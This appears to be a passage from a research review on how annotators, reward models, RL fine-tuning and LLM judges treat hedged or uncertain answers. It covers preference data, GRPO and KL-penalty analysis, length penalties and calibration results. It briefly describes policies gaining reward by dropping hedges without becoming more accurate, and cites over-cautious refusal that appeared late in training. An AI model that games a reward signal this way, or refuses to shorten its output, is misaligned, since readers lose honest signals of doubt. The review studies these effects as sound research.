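Zhou and colleagues describe annotators as biased against uncertainty. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) supports the same view on philosophical grounds, arguing that raters prefer polished, comprehensive answers and penalize admissions of ignorance, so training rewards fluency over evidence. In one example, a user asks when a package will arrive, and a chatbot with no shipping data replies that it should arrive within three to five business days. A rater could easily prefer this unfounded estimate to "I can't see your order". DeVilling uses arguments and examples to explain how such a bias could arise, but presents no new ratings that would measure it.

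The way annotators work makes such a bias plausible. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), annotators under time pressure may fall back on superficial features, and when answers have both strengths and weaknesses, they may judge by whichever aspect stands out. Many annotation forms also require annotators to choose an answer even when they can't tell which is right. Tone is easy to notice, so annotators could decide many of these cases by tone. The paper recommends an "unsure" option and pay that doesn't penalize deliberation.

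But an annotator who marks down a hedged answer may also be correctly judging it less useful. When both answers are correct, even the ideal ranking that Fein and colleagues proposed puts the unhedged answer above the hedged one.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), a user study, shows that the effect of hedges depends on where they fall. When the researchers placed hedges on exactly the outputs that were wrong, people's acceptance of those outputs fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct outputs did not change significantly. When the system instead placed hedges using an estimate of its own uncertainty, 69% of them fell on errors. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of correct outputs hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. These drops are only suggestive, because the researchers found no significant differences between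 this second condition and the one without hedges, but they are consistent with people treating a misplaced hedge as seriously as a well-placed one.

Whether hedges of that quality help depends on how burdensome checking is. If 69% of hedged answers are wrong, a player who relied on them in Marvin's game would lose $0.69 - 0.31 = 0.38$ points per answer on average. Looking them up loses no points, so the hedges are worth following. If each lookup deducted half a point, though, the player would lose less by relying on the hedged answers than by checking them. An annotator who finds checking tedious might reasonably see little value in a hedge that a doctor would want.

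The two explanations predict different choices when the answer is wrong. An annotator who judges usefulness and knows the facts should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident one. A biased annotator would still penalize the hedge. The counts by Zhou and colleagues don't separate correct texts from incorrect ones, so they are compatible with both explanations.

Annotation instructions can make this distinction explicit. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for generating preference data, includes a prompt for rating honesty by whether an answer's confidence matches its correctness. Correct, confident answers get the same rating as answers that contain mistakes but specify exactly what is uncertain. Answers that contain subtle mistakes and express only general uncertainty get a different rating. A specific, warranted hedge can therefore raise an answer's rating, provided the annotator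 can tell what is correct.

### How the lesson varies between datasets

Zhou and colleagues combined several datasets, but annotators in different projects respond to uncertainty differently. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand which features to look for. They converted each answer in a pair into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted one list from the other. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks such lists into simpler parts, to express the difference through 32 features, about four of which were active in a typical pair. A language model then described each feature in words by comparing pairs in which that feature was strong.

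To find out which features went with annotators' choices, they fitted the formula

$$P(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell),$$

where $z$ measures how much more of the feature A has than B, and $\ell$ is the standardized difference in their word counts. The constant $\alpha$ sets the baseline, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are the weights of the feature and of length. Including $\ell$ prevents a preference for longer answers from passing as a preference for the feature. Movva and colleagues then converted each weight into a change in the chance of being chosen. Several of the features concern uncertainty:

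| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in chance of being chosen (points) | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, such as disclaimers | −21 | 22% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Uncertainty instead of an answer | −10 | 12% |
| PRISM | Definitive opinions instead of uncertainty or neutrality | −8 | 22% |
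| Community Alignment | Advice that depends on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Reddit | A definitive answer | +8 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A definitive answer instead of hedging or refusing | +9 | 12% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Tentative language instead of assertive statements | +3 | 12% |

Preference datasets come from very different settings. LMArena collects votes from users who compare two models' answers, while the Reddit data uses upvotes on comments. PRISM encouraged participants to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They disliked answers that expressed uncertainty instead of engaging with the question, but they also disliked answers that took a definitive side. A reward model with one fixed penalty for doubt couldn't reproduce both preferences. To reproduce both, a model would have to distinguish an answer that uses uncertainty to avoid the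 question from one that explains why people disagree.

PRISM therefore supports the view that annotators can judge how useful an expression of uncertainty is. The two PKU-SafeRLHF features also seem to support this view, since annotators favoured definitive answers over "hedging or refusing" but also slightly favoured tentative language. The slight preference for tentative language may be noise, however, because only seven of that dataset's 16 features predicted preferences reliably, and ten had larger effects than tentative language did.

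The method isolates hedging less cleanly than adding a phrase to a fixed answer does. In HH-RLHF, a single feature covers both uncertainty and deflection, so annotators may have objected mainly to the missing answer. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding, which excludes many cases where a hedge could warn of an error. They also can't tell whether a feature caused the annotators' choices or was only correlated with something that did.

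Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on HH-RLHF could learn to avoid any uncertainty, when the annotators only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. Preferences about environmental sustainability in Community Alignment show how this can happen. Answers that emphasized sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically left or centre. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the requests. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and the losing answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. A reward model trained on such pairs might also lower the score of an answer about sustainability when the user had asked about it. Similarly, annotators might reject a pointless "I'm not sure" in answer to an easy question, and the reward model might then penalize the same words when the question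 is hard.

Even the largest effect in the table is modest by the standards of the OpenAssistant reward model. When an answer's chance of winning falls from 50% to 29%, its Bradley-Terry score drops by about 0.9 points. But the effects differ enough between datasets that the mix of training data matters. Developers often combine several preference datasets, and Movva and colleagues warn that conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the trained model in unexpected ways.

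Changing a small share of the labels can alter what a reward model learns, as Movva and colleagues showed in an experiment on refusals rather than hedges. LMArena users often voted against refusals of harmful requests, so the team reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest. A reward model trained on the original labels scored 8.9% on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. One trained on the altered data scored 46.2%.

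### Training pairs that favoured hedged answers

An experiment in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) suggests that training data can also push a reward model toward favouring hedges. Puri and Prakash were studying emergent misalignment, in which training on harmful examples from one narrow field leads to harmful behaviour in others. They fine-tuned two reward models, including the Llama-based Skywork model that strongly penalized "I'm not entirely sure" in the tests by Fein and colleagues. As a harmless comparison, they trained the Skywork model on 1,000 pairs of sound medical answers, with the politer answer in each pair labelled as chosen.

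The politer answers averaged 6.05 hedge words, compared with 4.43 in the rejected answers. After training, Puri and Prakash scored 799 new pairs, each with a harmful and a sound answer. The Spearman correlation between the within-pair difference in score and the difference in number of hedge words was 0.07 for the original reward model and 0.26 for the retrained one. One pass through 1,000 pairs had strengthened the correlation between additional hedge words and higher scores, although nobody had selected those pairs for hedging.

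The chosen and rejected answers also differed in ways other than hedging. The chosen answers were 29% longer and tended to be less specific, and 41% of them contained an exclamation mark, while none of the rejected answers did. The original reward model already tended to score longer answers higher, with a correlation of 0.34 between length and score. Longer answers have more room for hedge words, so some of the increase could reflect length. The retrained model might also have learned to reward politeness, with hedges counting as part of a polite tone.

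A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean that each hedge word adds more points, either. Training also made the scores of different answers much more similar, reducing the standard deviation of the score difference within pairs from 13.3 to 2.3 points. With less variation from other sources, even an unchanged effect of hedging would produce a higher correlation. Multiplying the correlation by this standard deviation gives a rough estimate of the effect in points, if the Spearman correlation is treated as an ordinary linear one. By this estimate, a one-standard-deviation difference in hedge words went with about 0.9 points before training and 0.6 afterwards. Hedging seems to have gained weight relative to other features while its effect in raw points shrank. The relative weight determines which of two answers scores higher, but measuring it properly would require training on pairs that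 differ only in their hedges.

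## How reinforcement fine-tuning changes how often a model hedges

When a reward model scores hedged answers lower, how much training reduces hedging depends on both the size of the penalty and the training settings. In theory, a penalty of a tenth of a point can remove almost all hedges under one setting and almost none under another.

### How far a KL penalty lets hedging fall

Many training runs try to maximize the average reward minus the KL penalty:

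$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the exponential rule from the first section by setting the derivative with respect to each answer's probability to zero. With $1/\beta$ in place of $\lambda$, the rule is

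$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

In the first section's example, a one-point cost per hedge and a $\beta$ of 0.5 reduced hedging from half of the answers to about 12%. Some hedges remain because moving further from the starting model increases the KL penalty:

| Share of answers hedged | Average reward lost to hedging | KL penalty | Total cost |
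|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The total cost is lowest at about 12%. Below that level, removing more hedges adds more to the KL penalty than it gains in reward. For a starting share $h_0$ and a hedge that costs $c$ points, the final share $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\,e^{-c/\beta}.$$

If hedging lowers the reward by two points instead of one, training reduces the share of hedged answers from 50% to about 2%. The final share also depends on the starting share. With a one-point penalty, a model that begins by hedging 90% of its answers still hedges 55% of them after training.

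Only the ratio $c/\beta$ enters the formula. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by that constant. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers identically and still produce policies that hedge at different rates, if one model's scores are more spread out. Benchmarks that report only ranking accuracy can't detect this difference.

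The formula describes where training would end if it ran to completion, so it can greatly overstate what happens in practice. Lamparth and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.02 in their experiment, where a one-point penalty would multiply the odds of hedging by $e^{-50}$, practically eliminating hedges, but they stopped after 600 updates. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a real policy may be unable to match the ideal distribution. In that case, when $\beta$ is small, the best achievable policy tends to concentrate on a few high-reward answers. Such a policy might produce only hedged or only plain answers even if both earned the same reward.

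A uniform penalty also changes what a reader can infer from whether an answer is hedged. Suppose a model is right on half of the questions, and it hedges 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. If training applies the one-point penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ and leaves the answers themselves unchanged, the hedged share falls to 35% for wrong answers and 3% for right ones. A hedge becomes a stronger warning, since 91% of hedged answers are wrong, up from 80%. But the share of plain answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 40%. This is a serious loss for readers who rely on plain statements nearly every time, as the participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues did.

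### Why small penalties can matter in GRPO

The standard version of GRPO can make a tiny penalty on hedging as influential as a larger one, because it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the policy writes eight equally correct answers and hedges four of them, and hedging lowers an answer's reward by 0.2 points. Every reward is then 0.1 above or below the average, and the standard deviation is also 0.1, so the plain answers get an advantage of +1 and the hedged ones −1. If hedging lowers the reward by only 0.02 points, the distance from the average and the standard deviation both shrink to 0.01, and the advantages are still +1 and −1.

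The same cancellation occurs with other mixtures of hedged and plain answers. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the standard deviation for a group whose rewards are all 0 or 1. If the two rewards are instead $d$ points apart, and a share $p$ of the answers gets the higher one, the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The advantages are then

$$A_{\text{plain}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{hedged}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}},$$

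and $d$ has dropped out. When only one of the eight answers is hedged, its advantage is about −2.6, while each plain answer gets about +0.4. Each remaining hedge thus gets a stronger push downward as hedging becomes rarer.

Differences in correctness normally limit this effect. Suppose four of the eight answers are right, a right answer earns one extra point, and two answers of each kind contain a hedge that lowers their reward by 0.02 points. The advantages are about 1.02 for plain right answers, 0.98 for hedged right answers, −0.98 for plain wrong answers and −1.02 for hedged wrong answers. The hedge changes the advantage by about 0.04, one-fiftieth of the change of 2 in the group of equally correct answers.

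A small hedging term therefore has the most influence on questions that the policy always gets right or always gets wrong. The always-wrong questions are more worrying because readers need a warning there. If all eight answers are wrong and half are hedged, the group contains no information about how to answer correctly, and GRPO trains the policy only to hedge less when it is wrong.

This extreme case is most likely when an automatic check supplies a reward of 1 or 0 and developers add a small term for hedging. A learned reward model's scores usually vary with other features of the answers, such as length and style. If those features alone gave the scores a standard deviation of one point, a 0.2-point penalty on hedging would change the advantage by only about 0.2. But the scores may vary much less within a group of very similar answers. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language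 Model Generations* (2025) warns that, with scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model, dividing by the standard deviation can magnify very small differences, including noise, to a size of about one. In its experiments, omitting this step improved the quality and diversity of the answers.

Group size also matters. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two answers, dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards preserves only the sign of the difference in reward. A plain answer therefore gets the same advantage whether its reward is a thousandth of a point or ten points higher than that of an otherwise identical hedged answer.

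Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, omits the division. In the eight-answer example, the advantages become ±0.1 for the larger penalty and ±0.01 for the smaller one, so a hedge with a tenth of the penalty is discouraged a tenth as strongly. For right-or-wrong rewards, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the division gives extra weight to improvements on the easiest and hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO weights every improvement in the success rate equally. The division can also distort rewards meant to encourage honest probabilities, and *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) links this distortion to overconfidence about uncertain outcomes.

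### Early comparisons of models before and after training

The clearest counts of hedging words before and after reinforcement fine-tuning come from Zhou and colleagues, who in 2023 tested two families of models that are now several generations old. They compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, a version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example answers, and a version with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They also compared LLaMA-2 base models with versions that had undergone both SFT and RLHF. Most prompts asked the model to answer a multiple-choice question and express how certain it was.

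The base and SFT models used more hedges than boosters, while the RLHF models did the reverse. Zhou and colleagues attribute the reversal to RLHF because the GPT-3 comparison included a model trained with SFT alone. The LLaMA-2 comparison can't separate the effects of SFT and RLHF. They also compared finished models, so other differences in training could have contributed.

The reward model they tested scored plain replies above boosted ones, so a policy trained on its scores should tend to use neither hedges nor boosters. But when a model is prompted for an expression of certainty, a plain statement is a poor reply, and the reward model scored boosters well above hedges. The change in the RLHF models is consistent with this ranking, although those models were trained with different reward models.

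The reversal didn't occur in every model. Zhou and colleagues tested nine publicly deployed models and found boosters in 20% of answers on average and hedges in 14%. Six models used significantly more boosters than hedges, but two of the smaller models, LLaMA-2-7B and Claude Instant, used more hedges than boosters.

Leng and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2024 with verbalized confidence. They asked models to answer questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They tested a Llama-3-8B model before and after PPO, and Tulu-2-7B before and after DPO. The ratings covered a wide range before this training and were mostly at the top of the scale afterwards.

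Leng and colleagues also ran PPO themselves and write that ordinary PPO made calibration worse, but their results are mixed. For Llama-3-8B, the expected calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons across six datasets and two ways of prompting. For Mistral-7B with direct answers, it rose on five of the six datasets, each time by less than 0.02.

Much of Llama-3-8B's improvement in calibration came from better answers rather than more cautious confidence ratings. On grade-school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose from 55% to 74% after PPO, and the calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. When a model is overconfident at every level, the calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding the error to the accuracy gives an average confidence of about 98% before PPO and nearly 100% afterwards, so the model expressed almost no doubt at either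 point.

Another pair of their runs shows more directly how a reward model's preference reaches the policy. Both runs used the same reward model, with no correction for its bias. In the first, the training prompts never asked for confidence. In the second, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did. The results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, without step-by-step reasoning, were:

| Training | Accuracy (%) | ECE | AUROC |
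|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 71.8 | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| PPO without confidence prompts | 76.4 | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence prompts | 77.5 | 0.22 | 0.51 |

By the same estimate, average confidence was about 93% after SFT, 94% after PPO without the confidence prompts, and nearly 100% after PPO with them. With the prompts, the AUROC also fell almost to 0.5, so the ratings no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The policy apparently learned to state high confidence mainly when training required it to write confidence ratings, because the reward model could then score high ratings above low ones. The effect was much weaker for Mistral-7B.

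This also suggests that ordinary training may affect hedges more than ratings. A policy rarely writes "Confidence: 4" in response to ordinary prompts, so training on them may leave that behaviour largely unchanged. "I think" and "perhaps" occur in all kinds of answers, so the reward model can affect their use in any training run.

### Newer models

Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly measures the probabilities that models assign to their words. These probabilities can show that a model has become less uncertain internally, but not how often it hedges.

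*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracks the first token of each answer as training moves from SFT through GRPO, and finds that probability becomes steadily more concentrated on a few openings. Many hedges come at the start of an answer, so this concentration could remove them if plain openings are the most likely when training begins, or make them more common if "I think" is.

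In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five base models from the Mistral, Qwen and LLaMA families with their post-trained versions on about 22,000 factual questions. They counted the wrong answers to which a model gave an average per-token probability of at least 0.95. Each base model made between 38 and 104 such errors, and its post-trained version made 10 to 35 times as many. For Qwen3-8B, the count rose from 50 to 1,768.

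Part of the increase came from the chat format in which post-trained models usually receive questions. In a separate comparison of three pairs, Huang and colleagues gave the post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, and confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. These ratios don't isolate the effect of rewards, because post-training includes SFT as well as reinforcement learning or DPO. To separate the effects, they followed one LLaMA model through successive training stages and concluded that SFT narrows the range of likely answers and preference training then widens the top answer's lead.

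Post-training could make it harder for models to hedge in the right places. Huang and colleagues found that variation in meaning across repeated answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones. Stated confidence may still be informative. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews earlier work that found post-trained models' stated confidence to be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though still prone to overconfidence.

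*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods more directly by tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO on identical data. SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, even though the model had already been through reinforcement learning. GRPO narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy, but the model's confidence remained too extreme. This matches the maths results of Leng and colleagues, where calibration improved because the answers became more accurate.

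*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) used a published word list to count hedges in the advice that people and recent deployed models gave to persuade quiz-takers. The people used hedging terms roughly 40% more often than the models. This is consistent with models losing hedges during training, but the study did not include versions of the models from before reinforcement fine-tuning. The models might also have hedged less because their task was to persuade.

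None of these newer studies counts hedging words in the same policy before and after reinforcement learning. The argument that training reduces hedging in current models therefore combines the older counts with newer measurements of reward models and token probabilities.

### What happened when longer answers cost more

Hedges make answers longer, so a reward that favours short answers may discourage them even if nobody intended it to. Developers often add such a reward because learned reward models tend to favour long answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, combines the score of a Skywork reward model with a penalty on answers that exceed a length limit.

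Lamparth and colleagues tested what a length penalty does to confidence. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the Llama-based Skywork reward model that penalized hedging so strongly in the tests by Fein and colleagues. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general requests, and the policy wrote four answers to each. The total reward was

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100},$$

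where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $\lambda$ here sets the strength of the length penalty. They tried values of 0, 4 and 8, with four runs at each value. Afterwards they tested the policies on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, asking for an answer and the probability that it was correct. MMLU served as a multiple-choice check on general ability.

| Measure | Before training | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=4$ | $\lambda=8$ |
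|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The strongest penalty ($\lambda=8$) shortened answers by about a sixth without hurting multiple-choice accuracy. But the policy got many more TriviaQA questions wrong, stated slightly higher confidence, and became worse at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. All of these changes were statistically significant, although the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy was wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. The changes at $\lambda=4$ were smaller and less certain.

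Without the length penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. This may not contradict the older findings that RLHF makes models more confident, because the starting model had already gone through its developer's post-training, the run was short, and general requests rarely call for a stated probability. Average confidence also barely changed in Leng and colleagues' PPO runs when the training prompts didn't ask the model to state it.

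Lamparth and colleagues call the wider problem reward bias substitution, in which correcting one bias in a reward can lead training to exploit another, correlated bias. They explain this case by saying that reward models treat expressed confidence as a sign of quality and penalize hedged correct answers, while the length penalty discourages the extra words that hedging requires.

The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" adds roughly nine tokens, so at $\lambda=8$ its length alone lowers the reward by about 0.7 points. In the earlier example, where $\beta$ was 0.5 and the reward model already deducted one point for the hedge, this further deduction would reduce the share of hedged answers from 12% to about 3%.

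One of their proofs shows how the same thing can happen when the reward for confidence stays fixed. It uses a simplified model in which features of answers, such as length and confidence, follow a normal distribution, and the reward is their sum. Removing length from the reward then changes the average confidence of the best policy by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(\text{length},\text{confidence})}{\beta}.$$

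If longer answers tend to sound less confident because they contain more hedges, the covariance is negative and average confidence rises. A benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers can't detect this rise, because it appears only in what the newly trained policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections for reward-model biases and found that none had been tested for how confident the resulting policies sound.

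The experiment doesn't establish that lost hedges caused the change, and Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test this link directly. They measured stated probabilities rather than hedging phrases. A length penalty doesn't directly favor higher probabilities, since "95%" is no shorter than "60%". For lost hedges to explain the change, the penalty would have had to remove hedges during training, and the resulting confident style would have had to carry over to the numbers the policy gave in the test.

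The loss of hedges also can't easily explain the largest effect. Between $\lambda=0$ and $\lambda=8$, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04. Removing "I think" from an answer doesn't make it wrong, so the length penalty must have changed something else. The researchers didn't measure whether the policy declined to answer more often, though they consider this an unlikely explanation.

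Length penalties may not always favour confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who examined a similar penalty in PPO with other policies and another reward model, and found that the main problem late in training was over-cautious refusal. A refusal can be very short, so a policy can shorten its responses by declining to answer as well as by dropping its hedges.

Lamparth and colleagues also used one training dataset, one reward model and one small policy, and a single LLM judge graded the trivia answers. They suggest checking whether the reward model gives higher scores to the more confident of the trained policy's answers when length is the same. Counting the hedges in answers from the twelve runs would test even more directly whether the penalty removed them.

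## Whether reward models mistake hedging for a sign of reasoning quality

Scoring hedged answers lower can be justified if they are wrong more often and the reward model can't identify correct answers, because the hedge is then useful evidence of an error. When the model can identify correct answers, the hedge adds no information about correctness, and a penalty may mean that the model mistakes the wording itself for a flaw in the reasoning.

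### When a lower score is a reasonable inference

Suppose that direct answers in some dataset are right 70% of the time and hedged answers 50%. Each training pair contains one answer of each kind, exactly one of the two is right, and annotators always choose it. The direct answer is then the chosen one in

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 0.5} = 70\%$$

of the pairs. The Bradley-Terry scores that reproduce these choices are the log-odds of being right, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. That is 0.85 for direct answers and 0 for hedged ones, so a reward model that knows nothing else about the answers should lower the score for a hedge by 0.85. If the data also contained pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong, and annotators chose between those at random, the penalty should be only 0.41.

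If the reward model can work out the answer itself, the 70% and 50% figures no longer matter, because a correct answer is correct however the writer phrases it. In that case, applying the same 0.85-point penalty means conflating hedging with reasoning quality.

Most cases fall between these two. If the wording and the content are independent pieces of evidence, their log-odds add up. A reward model that assigns an answer a 99% probability of being right based on its content should then assign it about 97.7% after accounting for the hedge. The hedge should reverse a ranking only when the content favoured the better answer by less than 0.85 in log-odds, or a probability below 70%. A penalty that regularly reverses clear rankings is therefore too large to be justified as inference.

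A reward model may score a correct answer lower when it is hedged because it mistakes hedging for a sign of poor reasoning, or because the hedge makes the answer less useful to the reader. Usefulness can't explain a lower score for hedging a wrong answer, so the clearest sign of the mistake is a penalty for hedging an answer that the reward model can recognise as wrong.

The invented accuracy gap is close to a measured one. In Zhou and colleagues' study of multiple-choice answers, boosted answers were right 53% of the time and hedged ones 32%, a difference of 0.87 in log-odds. The OpenAssistant reward model scored hedged replies about 2.7 points below boosted ones. The replies stopped before naming a capital, so the model had no answer to evaluate, and some penalty for hedging was reasonable. But if the accuracy gap was similar for the capital-city questions, it would justify only about a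 third of the 2.7-point penalty.

Even a justified penalty on hedging causes problems in reinforcement fine-tuning. The policy can gain the 0.85 points by deleting "I think" without making its answer any more likely to be right. Once it has done this often enough, the absence of a hedge no longer indicates a better answer.

### Wrong answers that the reward model ranks lower

Fein and colleagues found that reward models usually scored direct answers above hedged ones, whether the answers were right or wrong. The models could be mistaking hedging for a sign of poor reasoning, or they may be failing to detect the wrong answers. If a model misclassifies a wrong answer as correct, it makes sense for it to score the direct version higher.

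A rough calculation shows that such mistakes can't explain most of the result. The Llama-based Skywork model ranked the right answer above the wrong one in about 73% of plain pairs. If it had scored the hedged version higher for every wrong answer it ranked below the right one, hedged versions would have won about 73% of the comparisons between hedged and plain wrong answers. They won at most 10% on any of the four benchmarks. The model therefore penalized hedging even on most of the wrong answers it had ranked below the right ones. A lower ranking doesn't necessarily mean the model identified the answer as wrong, though, since the two scores may be almost equal.

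Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that removed the part of the hidden state that best separated hedged from direct answers. After the correction, all five reward models favoured direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had ranked incorrectly. This suggests that the penalty on hedging had been obscuring usable information about correctness. As with the uncorrected models, some of the pattern may come from how the researchers divided the questions.

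### LLM judges that have the correct answer

A judge given the correct answer has much less reason to rely on tone. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024; conference version 2025) introduced the EMBER benchmark, which includes this condition.

In the single-answer design, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and one model's answer, and marks the model's answer correct or incorrect. The 2,000 answers came from GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing, and people had already graded them. The researchers used GPT-4o to add hedges or boosters to the answers, drawing on the 20 most common phrases of each kind in lists collected by Zhou and colleagues. Annotators then checked that the edited answers read naturally.

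In the pairwise design, each judge received an instruction with one correct and one incorrect output and chose between them without a reference answer. The 823 instructions include simple tasks such as converting five seconds to milliseconds. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer contained a booster or a hedge. The single-answer columns cover GPT-4's answers, and the incorrect output in the pairwise columns was plain.

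| Judge | Single answer, booster | Single answer, hedge | Pairwise, booster | Pairwise, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −4.9 | −47.2 | −9.6 | −30.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | −0.4 | −3.0 | −5.2 | −16.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | −4.7 | −5.2 | −6.9 | −19.3 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.0 | +2.0 | −3.1 | −6.6 |
| GPT-4o | −1.5 | −19.0 | −2.4 | −5.0 |

GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plain but only 73.7% when they were hedged, even though it had the reference answer. The drop was 6.6 points for New Bing's correct answers. GPT-4-turbo was the exception and accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged.

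Most judges rejected more incorrect answers when those answers were hedged. Llama-3-8B correctly rejected 46.8% of GPT-4's incorrect answers when they were plain and 87.2% when they were hedged. But it was more likely to reject hedged answers whether or not they were correct, and its overall accuracy on GPT-4's answers fell from about 87% to 54%.

Boosters also lowered accuracy in most cases, so part of the loss may come from adding any phrase. In the pairwise design, GPT-4o's accuracy fell 2.4 points with a booster and 5.0 with a hedge, so about half of the loss from hedges was specific to hedging. When both outputs contained hedges, no judge's accuracy changed by more than 3.7 points. The judges could evidently still interpret hedged text, so the losses came mainly from comparing a hedged output with a plain one.

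Some of the single-answer losses may not be conflation. One of the added phrases was "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", and a strict grader might reasonably say that such a reply doesn't commit to an answer. For a human comparison, the researchers had nine annotators grade 100 answers, with three annotators each for the plain, boosted and hedged versions. Their accuracy was 87.3%, 87.3% and 87.0%, respectively.

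These figures make it unlikely that people share a bias as large as that of GPT-4o, whose overall accuracy on GPT-4's answers fell by about 15 points. They can't rule out a small bias. Rejecting hedged answers more often lowers accuracy on correct answers and raises it on incorrect ones, so the two effects partly cancel in overall accuracy. For this reason, Llama-3-70B's overall accuracy fell by only about one point, and a test with 100 answers couldn't detect a drop that small.

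The result also helps to interpret the preference data, in which people chose hedged texts less often. Those people were choosing the answer they liked better, while the EMBER annotators were checking answers against a reference. People can apparently set tone aside when checking correctness, which suggests that they dislike hedges more for reasons of usefulness or style than because they think the answer is wrong.

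In a final comparison, Llama-3-70B chose between outputs from GPT-4o and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, where both outputs might be right, or neither. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the time when its outputs were plain and 22.8% when they contained hedges. This shift of about 1.6 in log-odds is nearly twice the reasonable penalty in the invented example. Some reliance on tone is defensible without a reference answer, but this effect was large enough to reverse the ranking of the two models even though the content hadn't changed.

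All five judges are now several generations old. The larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o still lost 19 points.

### Newer judges and reward models

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested a wider range of systems on the JudgeBiasBench benchmark. They distinguish judgment error, which is misjudging the content (such as accepting 7 as the square root of 36), from judgment bias, which is changing a verdict when only irrelevant features change. One of the 12 biases they test is assertiveness bias, a tendency to favour confident answers over hedged ones.

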